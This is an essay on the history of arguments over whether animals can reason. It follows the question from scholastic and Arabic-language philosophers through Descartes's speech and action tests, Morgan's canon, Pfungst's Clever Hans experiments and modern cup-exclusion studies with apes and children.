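One objection is that animals do not seem very uniform. *On Metaphysics*, which may be by the physician and philosopher Abu Bakr al-Razi (died 925), had already discussed the same comparison with fire. Fire always heats, but a bird flies when it needs to and rests when it doesn't, and it feeds on some things and not on others. Adamson explains that the author took this as a sign of choice. Aquinas could answer that the bird's circumstances change while its nature does not. His claim would then be that animals of one kind do the same thing in the same circumstances. Two hounds with the same training that behaved differently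 at the same fork would count against that claim, and huntsmen knew that some hounds were cleverer than others.

The other difficulty is that variety, though it may be a sign of free choice, is a poor test of inference, because good reasoners should all reach the same conclusion in this case. Anyone who knows that the stag took one of three roads, and that it did not take the first or the second, will conclude that it took the third. If every hound took the third road, they might all have the same instinct, or they might all be drawing the only valid conclusion.

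The clock comparison can also accommodate any animal behaviour if the maker is God. A human clockmaker can provide only for what he foresees, so it would be very surprising if his clock dealt sensibly with a situation he had never imagined. An all-knowing maker foresees everything, so he would have provided for every act of an animal, however new or apt. Evidence could count against Aquinas's claim about uniformity, but not against his claim about divine art taken alone.

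### Cats, wolves and a thief

Steel has collected the scholastics' cases, which include many animals besides the hound. Roger Bacon described a cat that pulled the plug out of a tank to get at the fish. Albert the Great had heard of wolves that used pig-sized logs to practise snatching pigs. Other cases included a dog that was beaten with one stick and afterwards cringed from all sticks, as if it had formed the concept of a stick, chickens that feared foxes without ever having met one, and ants that stored food for the winter.

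Each case seemed to require a capacity that belonged to reason, and each time the scholastics attributed a similar power to the animal's sensitive soul instead. Aquinas allowed the sheep a "natural judgement" about the wolf. Albert attributed a "sort of prudence" to ants. Other writers spoke of a "power of cogitation" or "some likeness of free choice". Steel compares this to a game in which the players had to explain whatever an animal did without mentioning free will, universals or anything else on a forbidden list. He sees it as an early form of Morgan's canon, the later rule against crediting an animal with a higher faculty when a lower one can explain its behaviour.

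Oelze (2018), in *Animal Rationality*, gives the scholastics more credit. He agrees that most of them, if not all, reserved the rational soul for human beings. But he finds that between 1250 and 1350 they also asked whether an animal might go through rational processes without a rational soul, and gave quite different answers. His survey covers "quasi-reasoning" in Aquinas, imperfect arguments in Albert, and degrees of reasoning in John Buridan and Nicole Oresme.

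These two accounts are compatible. The scholastics considered it settled that dogs have no rational soul, because they held that a rational soul was immortal and that only a creature with one could sin or be saved, but they left much more room for debate about what goes on in a dog's mind. By the end they had conceded so many near-equivalents of judgement, prudence and inference that someone who defined reason as the capacity to infer might well have read several of them as saying that dogs have a little reason.

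Thomas de Bailly, a chancellor of the University of Paris in the early fourteenth century, mixed the closed question with the open one. He considered a dog that tracks a robber to a remote place and seizes the right man. He suggested that the dog might smell the robber's fear, or the odour he carries from the place where the theft happened. These are good suggestions, and could easily be tested by having the robber wash and change his clothes and placing a badly frightened stranger beside him. But Thomas also argued that a dog whose thinking went beyond the senses would be a human being, which would be unsuitable. Adam de Wodeham, at Oxford, likewise refused to grant dogs rational judgements because he could not see why they should not then "be called rational animals".

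Thomas's second argument rests on the old definition of a human being as a rational, mortal animal. Given that definition, a reasoning dog would be human. But the definition also means that the dog's body is not enough to show that it isn't human, since one has to know first that it doesn't reason. Thomas therefore assumes what he is trying to show, and nothing the dog did could have changed his answer.

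### The mouse and the oil

Some philosophers who wrote in Arabic were more willing to treat an animal's behaviour as evidence of reason. Their favourite example was a mouse that dips its tail into a narrow-necked bottle of oil and licks the oil off. Al-Jahiz (died 869), who compiled a huge *Book of Animals*, credited mice with foresight and, according to Steel, did not explicitly deny them reason.

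Abu Bakr al-Razi went further in a passage of his *Doubts About Galen* that Adamson translates, asking how anyone can say that beasts have no thought at all. He argues that the mouse must realise its head is too big for the neck of the bottle, and that it could not do this without conception and reflection. But Adamson points out that al-Razi is arguing there against a claim of Galen's, and that elsewhere he repeatedly denies animals reason and intellect. His main argument for denying them these is that reason lets us resist desire, whereas goats and bulls follow theirs. Steel says that al-Razi denied mice discursive thought, which fits these other works better than *Doubts About Galen*.

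Both of al-Razi's claims can be tested against evidence. If the mouse also dipped its tail into a wide bowl where its head would easily fit, or into a bottle of water when it wasn't thirsty, it would probably be following a habit that had once been rewarded. If it used its tail only where its head would not fit, al-Razi's account would be much more plausible. Bacon's cat could be tested similarly, by seeing whether it pulls plugs out of empty tanks. The retriever with a duck in its mouth seems to resist desire repeatedly. Avicenna's estimation could explain this restraint without appealing to reason, but a defender of al-Razi who adopted that explanation would have to say why human restraint is different.

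Fakhr al-Din al-Razi (died 1210) drew the conclusion that the others had avoided, that animals have rational souls. *Faḫr al-Dīn al-Rāzī on Animal Cognition and Immortality* (Adamson and Somma 2022) presents a passage in which he argues for this. He suggests that animals should be able to grasp universals, that they are aware of remaining the same individual over time, and that their behaviour shows planning and problem-solving. Steel remarks that al-Razi could call mice rational only by widening the range of activities that count as rational. That may be so, but Thomas de Bailly had in effect narrowed that range, and it is hard to see why only widening it should need justification.

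The question also mattered more to Fakhr al-Din al-Razi than to Abu Bakr al-Razi. Fakhr al-Din's arguments opened the possibility that animals are immortal. Abu Bakr thought it wrong to hurt animals without good cause, and Adamson finds that he based this on their capacity for pain and on the duty to imitate God's mercy. He could therefore deny them reason, as the Stoics had, without permitting cruelty.

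### When re-explaining is fair

When an animal seems clever, it is reasonable to look for a lower explanation, one that doesn't require reason. In the case of the dog at the fork, it is sensible to ask which way the wind was blowing. The English poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge thought in 1809 that the breeze explained the whole story. His explanation is a good one to propose because it can be tested on a day without a breeze.

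A lower faculty is harder to defend as an explanation if it gains a new power whenever an animal does something new. Adding a power is fair if there is separate evidence for it, as the man who gags at honey provides for estimation, and if its limits are stated before the next animal is observed. Without such limits, the sensitive soul can do whatever the rational soul can, as far as an observer can tell. Every feat E is then as probable without reason (R) as with it, so P(E|not R) = P(E|R), and seeing the feat leaves the odds of reason unchanged.

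If an animal is equally likely to behave cleverly whether or not it has reason, then its failure to do so is no evidence that it lacks reason. Yet the scholastics wanted to count such failures as evidence. They held that spiders and birds always build to a fixed pattern, and Aquinas relied on the sameness of animals' behaviour. It is inconsistent to treat what animals fail to do as proof that they lack reason while ruling out that anything they do could prove they have it. A theologian could still consistently deny them rational souls on the authority of Aristotle or scripture, but that denial would not be based on how animals behave.

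Fairness also requires applying the lower explanation to people, as Hume did in 1748. In a passage that Aberdein quotes, he wrote that the "experimental reasoning" on which the whole conduct of life depends is a kind of instinct that we share with beasts. This account is as deflating about dogs as Aquinas's, but it applies equally to humans.

In March 1615, before Descartes changed the terms of the debate, scholars at Cambridge held another formal debate, in front of King James I, on whether dogs can make syllogisms. John Preston argued that they can, and Matthew Wren answered that dogs have excellent noses but no logic. The moderator, Simon Reade, sided with Wren. The King, a keen huntsman, described a reasoning dog of his own and told Reade to think better of his dogs or less highly of himself. Reade got out of the disagreement by suggesting that dogs which hunt by royal prerogative must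 be exceptions to the laws that govern common hounds.

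## Speech as evidence: Descartes's two tests

The Greek word *logos* means both reason and speech. The Stoics called thought inner *logos* (*endiathetos*) and the speech that expresses it uttered *logos* (*prophorikos*). If speech expresses thought, a conversation ought to be better evidence of reason than a dog's choice of path. The French philosopher René Descartes (1596–1650) made the best-known case for this in his *Discourse on the Method* (1637). He thought that even the dullest human being could hold a conversation and that no animal or machine could. By then people had been arguing for centuries about whether animals talk.

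### Porphyry's crows and Montaigne's Basques

Sirkel notes that Porphyry presents the Stoics as denying animals both kinds of *logos*. Sextus Empiricus reports a subtler version of their view, in which crows, parrots and jays utter articulate sounds as people do, and humans differ from them only in having inner *logos*.

Porphyry, in *On abstinence from animal food*, started from a definition shared by several schools, that uttered *logos* is voice that signifies, by means of the tongue, what goes on in the soul. This definition doesn't require the voice to be human. He says that Scythian sounds to Greeks like the cries of cranes, yet no Greek concludes that Scythians cannot speak. Crows that reasoned as the Stoics did would conclude that only crows have language. Silence doesn't prove a lack of reason either, since the gods are silent and the Stoics believed them to be rational.

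The comparison with Scythian shows that a sound may have meaning even if we hear only noise, but not that animal sounds do have meaning. Greeks have other grounds for believing that Scythians talk, because some Greeks have learned the language and can translate it. Porphyry looked for similar grounds for believing that animals talk. He says, plausibly, that a hunter can tell from his dog's bark whether it is looking for a hare, has found it or has lost the scent. He also passes on a story that the sage Apollonius of Tyana understood a swallow telling other birds where an ass had spilt its load of corn. His own observation of a tame partridge he reared at Carthage is more useful. It replied to him in a voice unlike the one partridges use with each other, and only when he had spoken to it. However, he does not report that its reply varied with what he said.

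Montaigne, in *Apology for Raymond Sebond* (1580), asked of the barrier to understanding between people and animals, "why may it not be in our part as well as theirs?" He thought we understand animals about as well as they understand us, so they may take us for beasts for the same reason we take them for beasts. He argued that someone who can't understand a Basque shouldn't be surprised that he can't understand a dog. Montaigne also saw no reason why language had to be spoken. He had met deaf people who argued and told stories by signs, and he listed dozens of things anyone can express with the hands, from promising to mocking. Animals complain, rejoice, call for help and invite one another to love, and he asked what this was if not speech. His general rule was to infer similar faculties from similar effects.

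Collins, in *What Does It Mean to be Human, and Not Animal?* (2018), finds Montaigne's argument more eloquent than convincing. He agrees that it shows animals communicate, but not that their abilities come anywhere near ours, and he cites Montaigne's own prose as an example of what only humans can do. Collins also allows that the difference may be one of degree. This concedes most of what Montaigne wanted, since an animal with much less language than a human may still have some. But unlike Descartes, Montaigne never says what a conversation can do that barking can't, so he has no way of telling whether their effects really are alike.

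### The tests in the *Discourse*

In Part Five of the *Discourse on the Method*, Descartes writes that we could not tell a real monkey from a machine with a monkey's organs and outward shape. But if a machine resembled a human being and copied our actions as closely as practicable, we would have "two very certain means" of recognising that it was not a real human.

The language test is whether the thing can use words or other signs, as we do, to declare its thoughts. Descartes allows that a machine might utter words and even suit them to what happens to its body. It might ask what you wish to say to it when touched in one place, and cry out that you were hurting it when touched in another. But he holds that nobody can conceive of its arranging words diversely enough to respond to the meaning of everything said in its presence, "as even the most stupid human beings can do" (Gerald Massey's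 translation, which *Descartes's two tests for mind (and especially for animal mind)* prints beside the French). The replies must suit whatever anyone might say, though they don't have to be clever or true. A stock of prepared phrases would eventually lack a suitable reply.

The action test applies the same idea to everything else a machine might do. Descartes held that a machine might do some things as well as we do or better, but would inevitably fail at others, and that these failures would show it was acting from the arrangement of its organs and not from understanding. He explains this by calling reason a "universal instrument" that serves in every kind of situation, whereas an organ needs a particular arrangement for each action. A carpenter who has never seen a flood can still work out how to keep the water from his door, but on Descartes's view a mechanical carpenter could do so only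 if its maker had included a part for that task.

Simple arithmetic suggests why Descartes thought such a machine hopeless. A vocabulary of a thousand words allows 10²⁴ eight-word strings. If only one in a billion of these made sense, the machine would still need 10¹⁵ arrangements, each with its own reply, to answer eight-word remarks alone.

Descartes concludes that it is "morally impossible" for a machine to have enough arrangements to act in all the situations of life as reason makes us act. "Morally" here refers to practical certainty, not ethics. In his *Principles of Philosophy*, he describes moral certainty as certainty sufficient for ordinary life, even if God could have made things otherwise. People who have never been to Rome are morally certain that it is a town in Italy, although everyone who told them so might be lying. A machine that could cope with every situation would therefore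 not be a contradiction, but we could be certain enough for ordinary life that we would never meet one.

The weak premise in Descartes's argument is that a machine needs a separate arrangement of parts for each action. In the 1640s Blaise Pascal built a calculating machine out of a few toothed wheels. It could add any two numbers within its range, including pairs Pascal had never thought of, because the wheels carried out a method of adding instead of storing a table of answers. A machine can therefore produce far more results than it has parts, and there are now machines that answer nearly anything people type to them. Descartes was right that no one could prepare a reply to every remark in advance, but he was mistaken if he thought a machine had no other way to reply.

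### From machines to animals

Descartes then applies both tests to animals. He claims that no human being, "not even the insane", is too stupid to put words together to convey thoughts, and that no animal can do so, however perfect it is. He argues that animals don't fail for lack of organs, because magpies and parrots pronounce words as well as we do without showing that they think what they are saying. People born deaf and mute lack the use of those organs at least as much as animals do, yet they usually invent signs, which the people around them learn. He infers that animals have no reason at all, rather than just less than humans, since talking evidently takes very little.

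Descartes's inference from speech is better designed than Augustine's argument from mastery, which could show at most that people have more reason than oxen. Descartes set the standard at the level of the dullest speaker so that any creature with even a little reason would pass.

Descartes treats the skill of animals the same way as that of machines. Many animals surpass us in some actions but show no skill at all in many others. If their successes came from reason, he argues, they would do better than us at everything. Nobody credits a clock with a mind, though it is made of wheels and springs and tells the time more accurately than we can with all our wisdom.

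Mechanism was a new kind of lower explanation. The scholastics had explained the sheep's flight and the hound's choice by the powers of a sensitive soul, and they could always add another power. Descartes replaced that soul with matter in motion and said beforehand what matter in motion could not do, so an animal that answered questions would have refuted him. He also applied mechanism to some human behavior. In a 1646 letter to the Marquess of Newcastle, which *Descartes on the significance of language* reproduces, he notes that we often walk and eat without thinking about it, and that we throw out our hands in a fall even if we have resolved not to. He had heard that sleepwalkers sometimes swim across rivers in which they would drown if awake.

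### Passions and titbits

Descartes states the language test more strictly in the same letter. He writes that the only outward actions that can show an observer that our body contains a soul with thoughts are words or other signs that are relevant to particular topics and express no passion. He says "other signs" to include deaf people who sign. The signs must be relevant to exclude parrots without excluding madmen, whose speech has a topic "even though it does not follow reason". They must express no passion to exclude cries of joy or sadness, and also anything an animal learns by training. His example is a magpie that says good-day to its mistress. If she has always given it a treat for doing so, the word expresses its hope of eating. He thinks the tricks of dogs, horses and monkeys likewise express only fear, hope or joy.

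In a 1649 letter to Henry More, a Cambridge philosopher who had objected to his view of animals, Descartes repeated that no one had ever seen an animal use real speech. By real speech he meant indicating something that relates only to thought and not to natural impulse. He classed a dog wagging its tail as a movement that accompanies a passion. In the same correspondence he remarked that his opinion clears people of any suspicion of crime when they eat animals.

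The condition about passion is reasonable for the magpie, which has one phrase, one occasion for it and one reward. But a waiter who wishes a customer good evening may be hoping for a tip, and nobody takes his greeting as a sign that he can't think. We know he can think because he could also discuss the weather or the wine, and the test in the *Discourse* was meant to detect this variety of replies. If an observer can instead disqualify a sign by finding some hope or fear behind it, very few signs from an animal will count as evidence of reason. A dog that fetched its owner to a child who had fallen down a well would surely be agitated, and Descartes could attribute its barking to that.

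Montaigne's question still needed an answer, because animals might be telling each other things that we fail to understand. Descartes replied to Newcastle that dogs and some other animals express their passions to us, so "they would express their thoughts also if they had any". This doesn't follow, because a traveller who speaks no Hungarian can use his face and hands to show a Hungarian that he is hungry or frightened, but not to convey his opinion of the land tax. The reply has very little force for whales, but it has more for dogs than for most animals, because dogs have lived with people for thousands of years and the families of deaf people learn their signs in much less time.

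### What a pass or a failure would prove

Commentators disagree about what Descartes took the results to show. Lex Newman (2001), in *Unmasking Descartes's Case for the Bête Machine Doctrine*, counts Jonathan Bennett, Noam Chomsky, John Cottingham and Margaret Wilson among those who think he meant that whatever passes the tests has reason and whatever fails has none. Newman argues that Descartes drew a conclusion only from failure. On his reading, Descartes believed that God could build a machine to imitate any human performance, but that no machine could use words *in order to* declare a thought, because machines have no thoughts. The difference lies in how the machine produces the words, and an observer may never be able to detect it.

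For Newman, the tests are therefore a way of exposing machines that appear to reason. An observer supposes that some clever act came from reason. If it did, the animal should adapt when circumstances change, because reason is a universal instrument. The observer changes the circumstances, and if the animal carries on as before, he gives up the supposition. Newman borrows the example of the digger wasp *Sphex*, which stings a cricket, drags it to the edge of its burrow, goes in to inspect and then comes out to pull the cricket inside. When an experimenter moved the cricket a few inches during the inspection, the wasp dragged it back to the edge and went in to inspect again, and it did this forty times. But the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who had tried the same experiment in the nineteenth century, also found a colony whose wasps abandoned the routine after two or three rounds.

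Sankey (2010), in *Descartes's Language Test and Ape Language Research*, comes close to reversing Newman's account. He takes Descartes to treat language as evidence of thought, not as a condition for it. If an animal does not talk, we merely lack the evidence of a mind that its speech would give us.

Each of these readings fits poorly with something Descartes wrote. Newman's fits the stated purpose of the tests, which is to recognise that certain machines are *not* real humans. It does not fit the Newcastle letter, where Descartes says that words are the only outward action that can show a soul. Newman replies that the passage is short and leaves much open, including whether Descartes was thinking of every possible machine or only of machines with bodies like ours. That is true, but it is a weak reply because Descartes's statement is plain. Sankey's reading fits a concession in the letters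 to More, that nobody can prove animals have no thought because the human mind does not reach into their hearts. It fits badly with the claim in the *Discourse* that animals have no reason at all, which Sankey himself quotes. The two-way reading probably matches the texts best, if we take both results as only morally certain.

The strength of the test depends on two probabilities. Let R stand for "has reason", as before, and E for "can answer whatever anyone says". Descartes held that talking takes very little reason, which makes P(E|R) high, and that no machine could do it, which makes P(E|not R) close to zero. If he was right about both, passing or failing the test is nearly decisive. Suppose that 99 in 100 kinds of creature with reason can talk, and that no kind without reason can. Finding that a kind cannot talk then divides the odds that it has reason by 100. If only half of the kinds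 with reason can talk, the same finding halves the odds, although a creature that did talk would still be certain to have reason.

Talking is good evidence of reason as long as nothing without reason can talk, but being unable to talk is good evidence that a thing lacks reason only if nearly everything with reason can. Descartes gave an argument, however flawed, for the first claim in his account of organs and their arrangements. He offered little support for the second beyond the observation that even stupid people talk. He may also have contradicted himself. He says in Part One of the *Discourse*, in a passage that Ptak (2012) reprints, that he is inclined to believe reason is complete in each individual, and that people differ only in such things as quickness of thought, imagination and memory. If even the stupidest speaker has complete reason, his speech can't show that a little reason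 is enough for speaking.

Descartes could answer that a being has either all of reason or none of it, but he would then be assuming what Montaigne denied. Montaigne had written that one man may differ from another more than a given animal differs from a given man, and *Montaigne and Ethics* interprets him as placing people and animals on a single scale of excellence. Descartes mentions the remark to Newcastle and objects that every human being uses signs to express thoughts, while no animal does. But this difference in behavior might come from having different amounts of reason.

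At the end of the letter, Descartes considers the possibility that animals have thoughts like ours but much less perfect. He replies that they would then have immortal souls, and that there is no reason to believe this of some animals without believing it of all, including oysters and sponges. But dogs do many things that sponges don't, and some of these might be a reason to believe it of dogs and not of sponges.

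A creature that never does anything requiring reason might still have reason and not use it. Newman thinks Descartes dismissed this possibility by appealing to a principle of parsimony, that we should not suppose souls where they explain nothing. This principle justifies leaving reason out of our account of an animal until we need it to explain something, but it doesn't show that the animal lacks reason.

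### Why the language test carries the weight

The action test has no clear pass mark. No human being copes with every situation, and people who are brilliant at one thing are often hopeless at another. An astronomer's inability to cook doesn't show that he does astronomy without reason. Descartes might reply that the astronomer could learn to cook, which is fair, but some animals learn too, so the difference between humans and animals would lie in how much and how widely they learn. Descartes also argues that clever animals would outdo us in everything if they had reason. He overlooks the possibility that a swallow finds its way by some special organ and also has a modest amount of reason.

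Anatomy makes the comparison harder still. A swallow's failure to open a box tells us nothing about its reason, because it has no hands. Newman therefore limits the test to behaviour the animal's body is capable of. He also observes that Descartes, in the *Discourse*, examines none of the particular feats that Montaigne had described. He suggests that Descartes may have thought the language test made this unnecessary. If speaking takes very little reason, an animal that can't speak can't be using reason to navigate better than we do.

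The Newcastle letter supports this, since Descartes says there that only words or similar signs can reveal a thinking soul. Conversation is also much more convenient for an examiner, who can ask about a flood and a lawsuit within ten minutes without having to arrange either.

### People who fail

Descartes's own example of deaf people supports his argument better than the parrots do. Parrots show that having the organs of speech is not enough to make a creature talk, but they leave open whether apes would talk if they had such organs. Deaf people show that a thinking being without usable speech can express itself by other means, and apes have hands they could gesture with. Later evidence supports Descartes on the main point. Deaf children whose families do not sign commonly invent their own gestures, and in Nicaragua, after new schools brought deaf children together from the late 1970s, the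 children created a full sign language that no adult had taught them.

But the example also supports Porphyry. An examiner who knew nothing of signing and tested a deaf man by speaking to him would have recorded a failure. Descartes avoided this mistake because he knew that companions who take the time can learn a deaf person's signs. Few people have spent comparable time trying to learn what animals' signals mean to other animals, so the same mistake may still be possible with animals.

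Descartes was wrong to claim that no human being is too impaired to convey thoughts in words or signs. Some people with profound intellectual disabilities never use either, infants can't talk yet, and some people lose nearly all their language after a stroke. The stroke patients matter most for the logic of the test, because some who can no longer put together or understand an ordinary sentence can still do arithmetic, which shows that they can reason even though they fail the language test.

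Porphyry had used the same kind of case against the Stoics. According to Sirkel, he pointed out that many people seem to live by perception alone, without intellect, and asked why justice should cover them but not the ox that ploughs. Descartes addressed the difficulty in his letter to More. He wrote that he would not judge that infants have minds if he did not see that they have the same nature as adults, whereas animals never reach an age at which they show any certain sign of thought. He hints at a similar rule in the *Discourse*, where he says it would be incredible if the best monkeys or parrots could not speak as well as the stupidest child, or at least one with a defective brain, unless their souls were wholly different from ours. Newman suggests that for Descartes one speaking member may be enough to keep a whole species from being shown to lack reason.

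Crediting an individual with reason because its species talks is sensible for infants, since nearly all of them will talk within a few years. It makes much less sense for a man who has never talked and never will. Belonging to a talking species is some evidence that he has unexpressed thoughts, but that evidence comes from other people's conversation, not his own. If the rule holds, it must also hold for other species, so a single ape that answered whatever people said to it would be enough to credit every ape with reason.

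### La Mettrie's ape

The French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie proposed teaching an ape to speak. In *L'Homme machine* (*Man a Machine*), which appeared at the end of 1747, he argued that human beings, like animals, are machines, and that apes resemble us closely enough in brain and body to be worth teaching. He wanted an ape that was neither too young nor too old, with as intelligent a face as possible. He would send it to a teacher like Johann Conrad Amman, a Swiss doctor who had taught deaf pupils to speak by having them watch his mouth, feel the vibration in his throat and copy the movements in front of a mirror. La Mettrie thought that if the lessons worked, the ape would no longer be a wild or defective man but a perfect one, "a little gentleman".

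La Mettrie thus accepted that speech is the mark of a mind like ours, but he denied that an untaught animal's silence is strong evidence of what it could do. Porphyry had already suggested that some animals may be silent because nobody has taught them, or because their vocal organs are badly formed. Amman's pupils made this more plausible, since many people had thought they could not learn to speak until someone found a way to teach them. But La Mettrie did not allow for the fact that an ape's brain gives it far less control of its voice than ours gives us, so an ape's failure at Amman's school would have proved little. In the twentieth century researchers tried hand signs and keyboards instead, with disputed results.

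If an ape learned only twenty phrases, Descartes could say, as he did of the magpie, that it was performing for titbits. He could not give that reply if the ape could discuss its lessons with a stranger, because by his own account nothing without reason could do that.

Sankey raises a problem for the case where an ape fully learns to talk. Either it had a mind before the lessons or it acquired one from them. If it already had one, an animal can think without language, and the silence of other apes is no longer strong evidence that they lack minds. If it acquired one, education can give a mind to a creature that had none. La Mettrie would have happily accepted this second possibility, since he thought people also became what they are by learning to use signs. Descartes could accept neither, because he took the silence of animals as proof that they have no reason, and he held that God creates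 the rational soul separately and that it cannot arise from matter.

### Whether Descartes fitted the test to its result

Descartes's letter to Newcastle contains some evidence that his criterion is circular by calibration, meaning that he fitted it in advance to the beings he wanted to pass. He explains his conditions by saying whom each one is meant to include or exclude. Excluding parrots is fair on independent grounds, because repeating a phrase requires no understanding of it. Including madmen is harder to defend, because Descartes says that their speech does not follow reason, yet he words the criterion so that they pass.

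Descartes has a partial defence, because in the letter he is looking for thought of any quality. A man who believes his body is made of glass, and talks consistently about it, is thinking, however badly. The Stoics made a similar distinction when they credited almost everybody with reason but almost nobody with right reason. By the same standard, an animal whose signals were muddled but about something would also have to count as thinking.

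Descartes's central demand, that a speaker reply aptly to whatever anyone may say, is not circular. Someone who had never met a human being could work out that a general capacity to reason would help a creature answer remarks it had not heard before, and that a fixed set of responses would not. The demand also leaves the result open, since an examiner can judge whether a reply fits a question without knowing what gave it. Descartes named in advance something that would have proved him wrong about animals and machines, whereas Thomas de Bailly had ruled out a reasoning dog by definition.

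Descartes's argument is circular where he treats an animal's failure to talk as proof that it has no reason. To draw that conclusion, he needed to know that beings with reason nearly always talk, but the only such beings he had counted were human. He would not have counted an animal that reasoned without talking, because it would have failed the test. He also believed, before testing anyone, that reason was complete in every human being, so he still attributed it to people who could not talk.

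## Controlled experiments on animals

Descartes never tried his tests on an animal. For another two and a half centuries, most of the evidence came from anecdotes, which usually described animals that had already learned their tricks. In the 1890s, a few psychologists began to set up situations in which rival explanations of a clever act predicted different behavior, so they could check which prediction was correct.

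### Morgan's terrier and Morgan's canon

Conwy Lloyd Morgan (1852–1936), one of the founders of comparative psychology, had a fox terrier named Tony who opened the front gate by putting his head under the latch, lifting it and waiting for the gate to swing open. In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*, Morgan records that Tony discovered the trick by accident, though a visitor might well have thought that the dog understood latches. Tony had spent three or four minutes poking his head between the railings to look at the road when he happened to lift the latch, and he had already turned to look elsewhere when he noticed the gate moving. He improved gradually, taking nearly three weeks and about a dozen outings before he went straight to the right gap. A dog that had grasped what the latch did would probably have improved suddenly.

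Morgan also threw a ball into a corner where two walls met, so that it glanced off to the left. Within a few days Tony was taking a short cut to meet it. Then Morgan aimed at the other wall. Tony raced off to the left and searched for eleven minutes. He eventually learned the short cut to the right, but never learned to tell from the direction of the throw which way the ball would bounce.

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in small wooden cages that opened when the cat pulled a loop or pressed a lever. The cats clawed about until they hit on the right movement, and over many trials they stopped making the useless movements. Thorndike opened some cages whenever the cat licked itself, and those cats learned to lick themselves to get out. Success with the loop therefore does not prove that the cats understood how it worked. But a cat that could not see the mechanism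 had little opportunity to understand it, so the experiment is poor evidence that cats never understand such mechanisms.

Morgan judged Tony by a rule now called Morgan's canon. The 1894 version forbids explaining an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can account for it. He later spoke of "processes" instead of faculties. He also added a proviso, which readers often forget, that allows a higher explanation if there is already independent evidence that the animal has the higher process.

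Morgan defended the canon by appeal to evolution, not as a preference for simple explanations, which is how many people treat it. He admitted that it would often be simpler to say that an animal reasons than to trace a complicated set of associations, just as it would be simpler to explain the Colorado canyon by a sudden crack in the earth than by ages of erosion. He argued that natural selection develops the faculties useful to each species, so a dog's faculties need not all be weaker versions of ours. It may surpass us in one faculty and lack another. Higher faculties evolved from lower ones, and a given animal may be at a stage where the higher ones have not appeared, so nobody should assume that it has them without good reason.

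Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, think philosophers were wrong to dismiss this argument, though they do not set out to defend it. They trace it to two assumptions: that an animal with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If lower faculties were enough for everything a dog does, a higher one would have brought no advantage and would not have evolved. But explaining how Tony opens a gate does not explain everything he does. It does not explain how he deals with other dogs, for example, and a higher faculty might have evolved for that.

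Morgan also considered the objection that the canon is ungenerous to animals. He replied that an ungenerous view of a neighbour may do him a grave wrong, but an ungenerous view of an animal's faculties hardly has comparable consequences. However, such views affect how people treat animals. The Stoics and Descartes had both used theirs to justify eating them.

A contemporary, L. T. Hobhouse, who tested dogs, monkeys and an elephant, complained that Morgan defined reason too narrowly. We say that a man who explains a latch to a child reasons, and that a horse that lifts the latch does not, because it has only found out what works. But a physicist might say that the man knows nothing about the latch unless he recognises it as a lever, and a metaphysician might make a similar complaint about the physicist. Morgan answered that all definitions are arbitrary, and that his animals showed no analysis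 at all, not merely a lower grade of it. He quoted Hobhouse's own report that none of his animals, except possibly the monkeys, had understood why they had to push back a bolt. If an animal did show some analysis, however, Morgan would have to decide how much was enough, and Hobhouse's complaint would apply again.

### Clever Hans

In 1904 a Berlin horse called Hans was famous for reading, spelling, doing arithmetic and naming musical notes. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, had taught him to tap out answers with his foot. A group of experts including the psychologist Carl Stumpf found no sign of the usual trainers' tricks. Oskar Pfungst explained how Hans got his answers in an investigation published in 1907.

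In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst reasoned that if the horse could think, it should not matter whether the questioner knew the answer. He therefore alternated trials in which the questioner knew it with trials in which nobody present did, so that tiredness or strange surroundings could not explain a difference in results. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the total.

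| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 trials | 8% of 49 trials |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

When the questioner knew the answer, Hans would do well whether he could add or was taking cues, so neither these trials nor his successes in front of crowds could show which explanation was right. The explanations predicted different results only when the questioner did not know the answer, and in those trials Hans got at most one answer in ten right.

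Pfungst next looked for the cue. He put large blinders on Hans and found 89% of the answers correct in the 56 trials where the horse saw the questioner, but only 6% in the 35 where he certainly did not. In 11 others, nobody could be sure whether he did. In an earlier series with smaller blinders, Hans kept straining to see around them, and 39 of 108 trials were doubtful. Von Osten counted these as trials in which the horse could not see. On that count, Hans would have been right about 53% of the time without seeing the questioner, which would have wrongly suggested that he did not need to.

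The cue was a movement of the head. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch Hans's foot, and the horse began tapping. When he reached the right number, they raised their heads a little without knowing it, and he stopped. Von Osten's movement was so small that Pfungst found it hard to see, and observers told Pfungst that he made it too. Pfungst then showed that he could spoil the horse's answers by suppressing the movement, and produce any answer he liked by making it on purpose.

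This is a much better lower explanation than the scholastics usually had. It specified exactly what Hans was responding to, and Pfungst could turn the performance on and off by changing that one thing. He concluded that Hans could not read, count or calculate. Inferring that horses never reason about anything would be rash. Hans got bread, carrots or sugar for correct answers, and watching the questioner was a very good way to earn them.

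### Apes, children and cups

Researchers can also use Pfungst's method to test the inference that Chrysippus attributed to his dog. In 2004 the psychologist Josep Call reported tests with chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans. He hid food in one of two cups, then either let the ape see into the empty cup or shook that cup, which made no sound. Some apes then chose the other cup, though they had no direct information about it. Call also checked whether the apes were simply attracted to noise, but they did not treat an arbitrary sound as a sign of food. This suggests that they understood something about how food makes a shaken cup rattle.

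Even if the experimenter controls for smell, an ape could easily succeed at the two-cup task without completing the inference. It could avoid the empty cup and take whatever else was there, without needing the premise "A or B" or the conclusion "therefore B".

Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey addressed this in 2016 with four cups. They hid one prize in cup A or B and another in C or D, then showed the child that A was empty. A child who reasons by exclusion knows that B has a prize, while C and D each have an even chance of one. A child who merely avoids A has no reason to prefer B and will choose it one time in three. Infants of 17 months can do the two-cup task, but with four cups, children of two and a half failed and children from three to five succeeded.

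Suppose a subject reasoning by exclusion would choose B nine times in ten, allowing for lapses. If a subject then chose B eight times out of ten, the odds that it was reasoning by exclusion rather than merely avoiding the empty cup would increase by a factor of about 64. With two cups, the same score would leave those odds unchanged, because both methods lead to the same cup.

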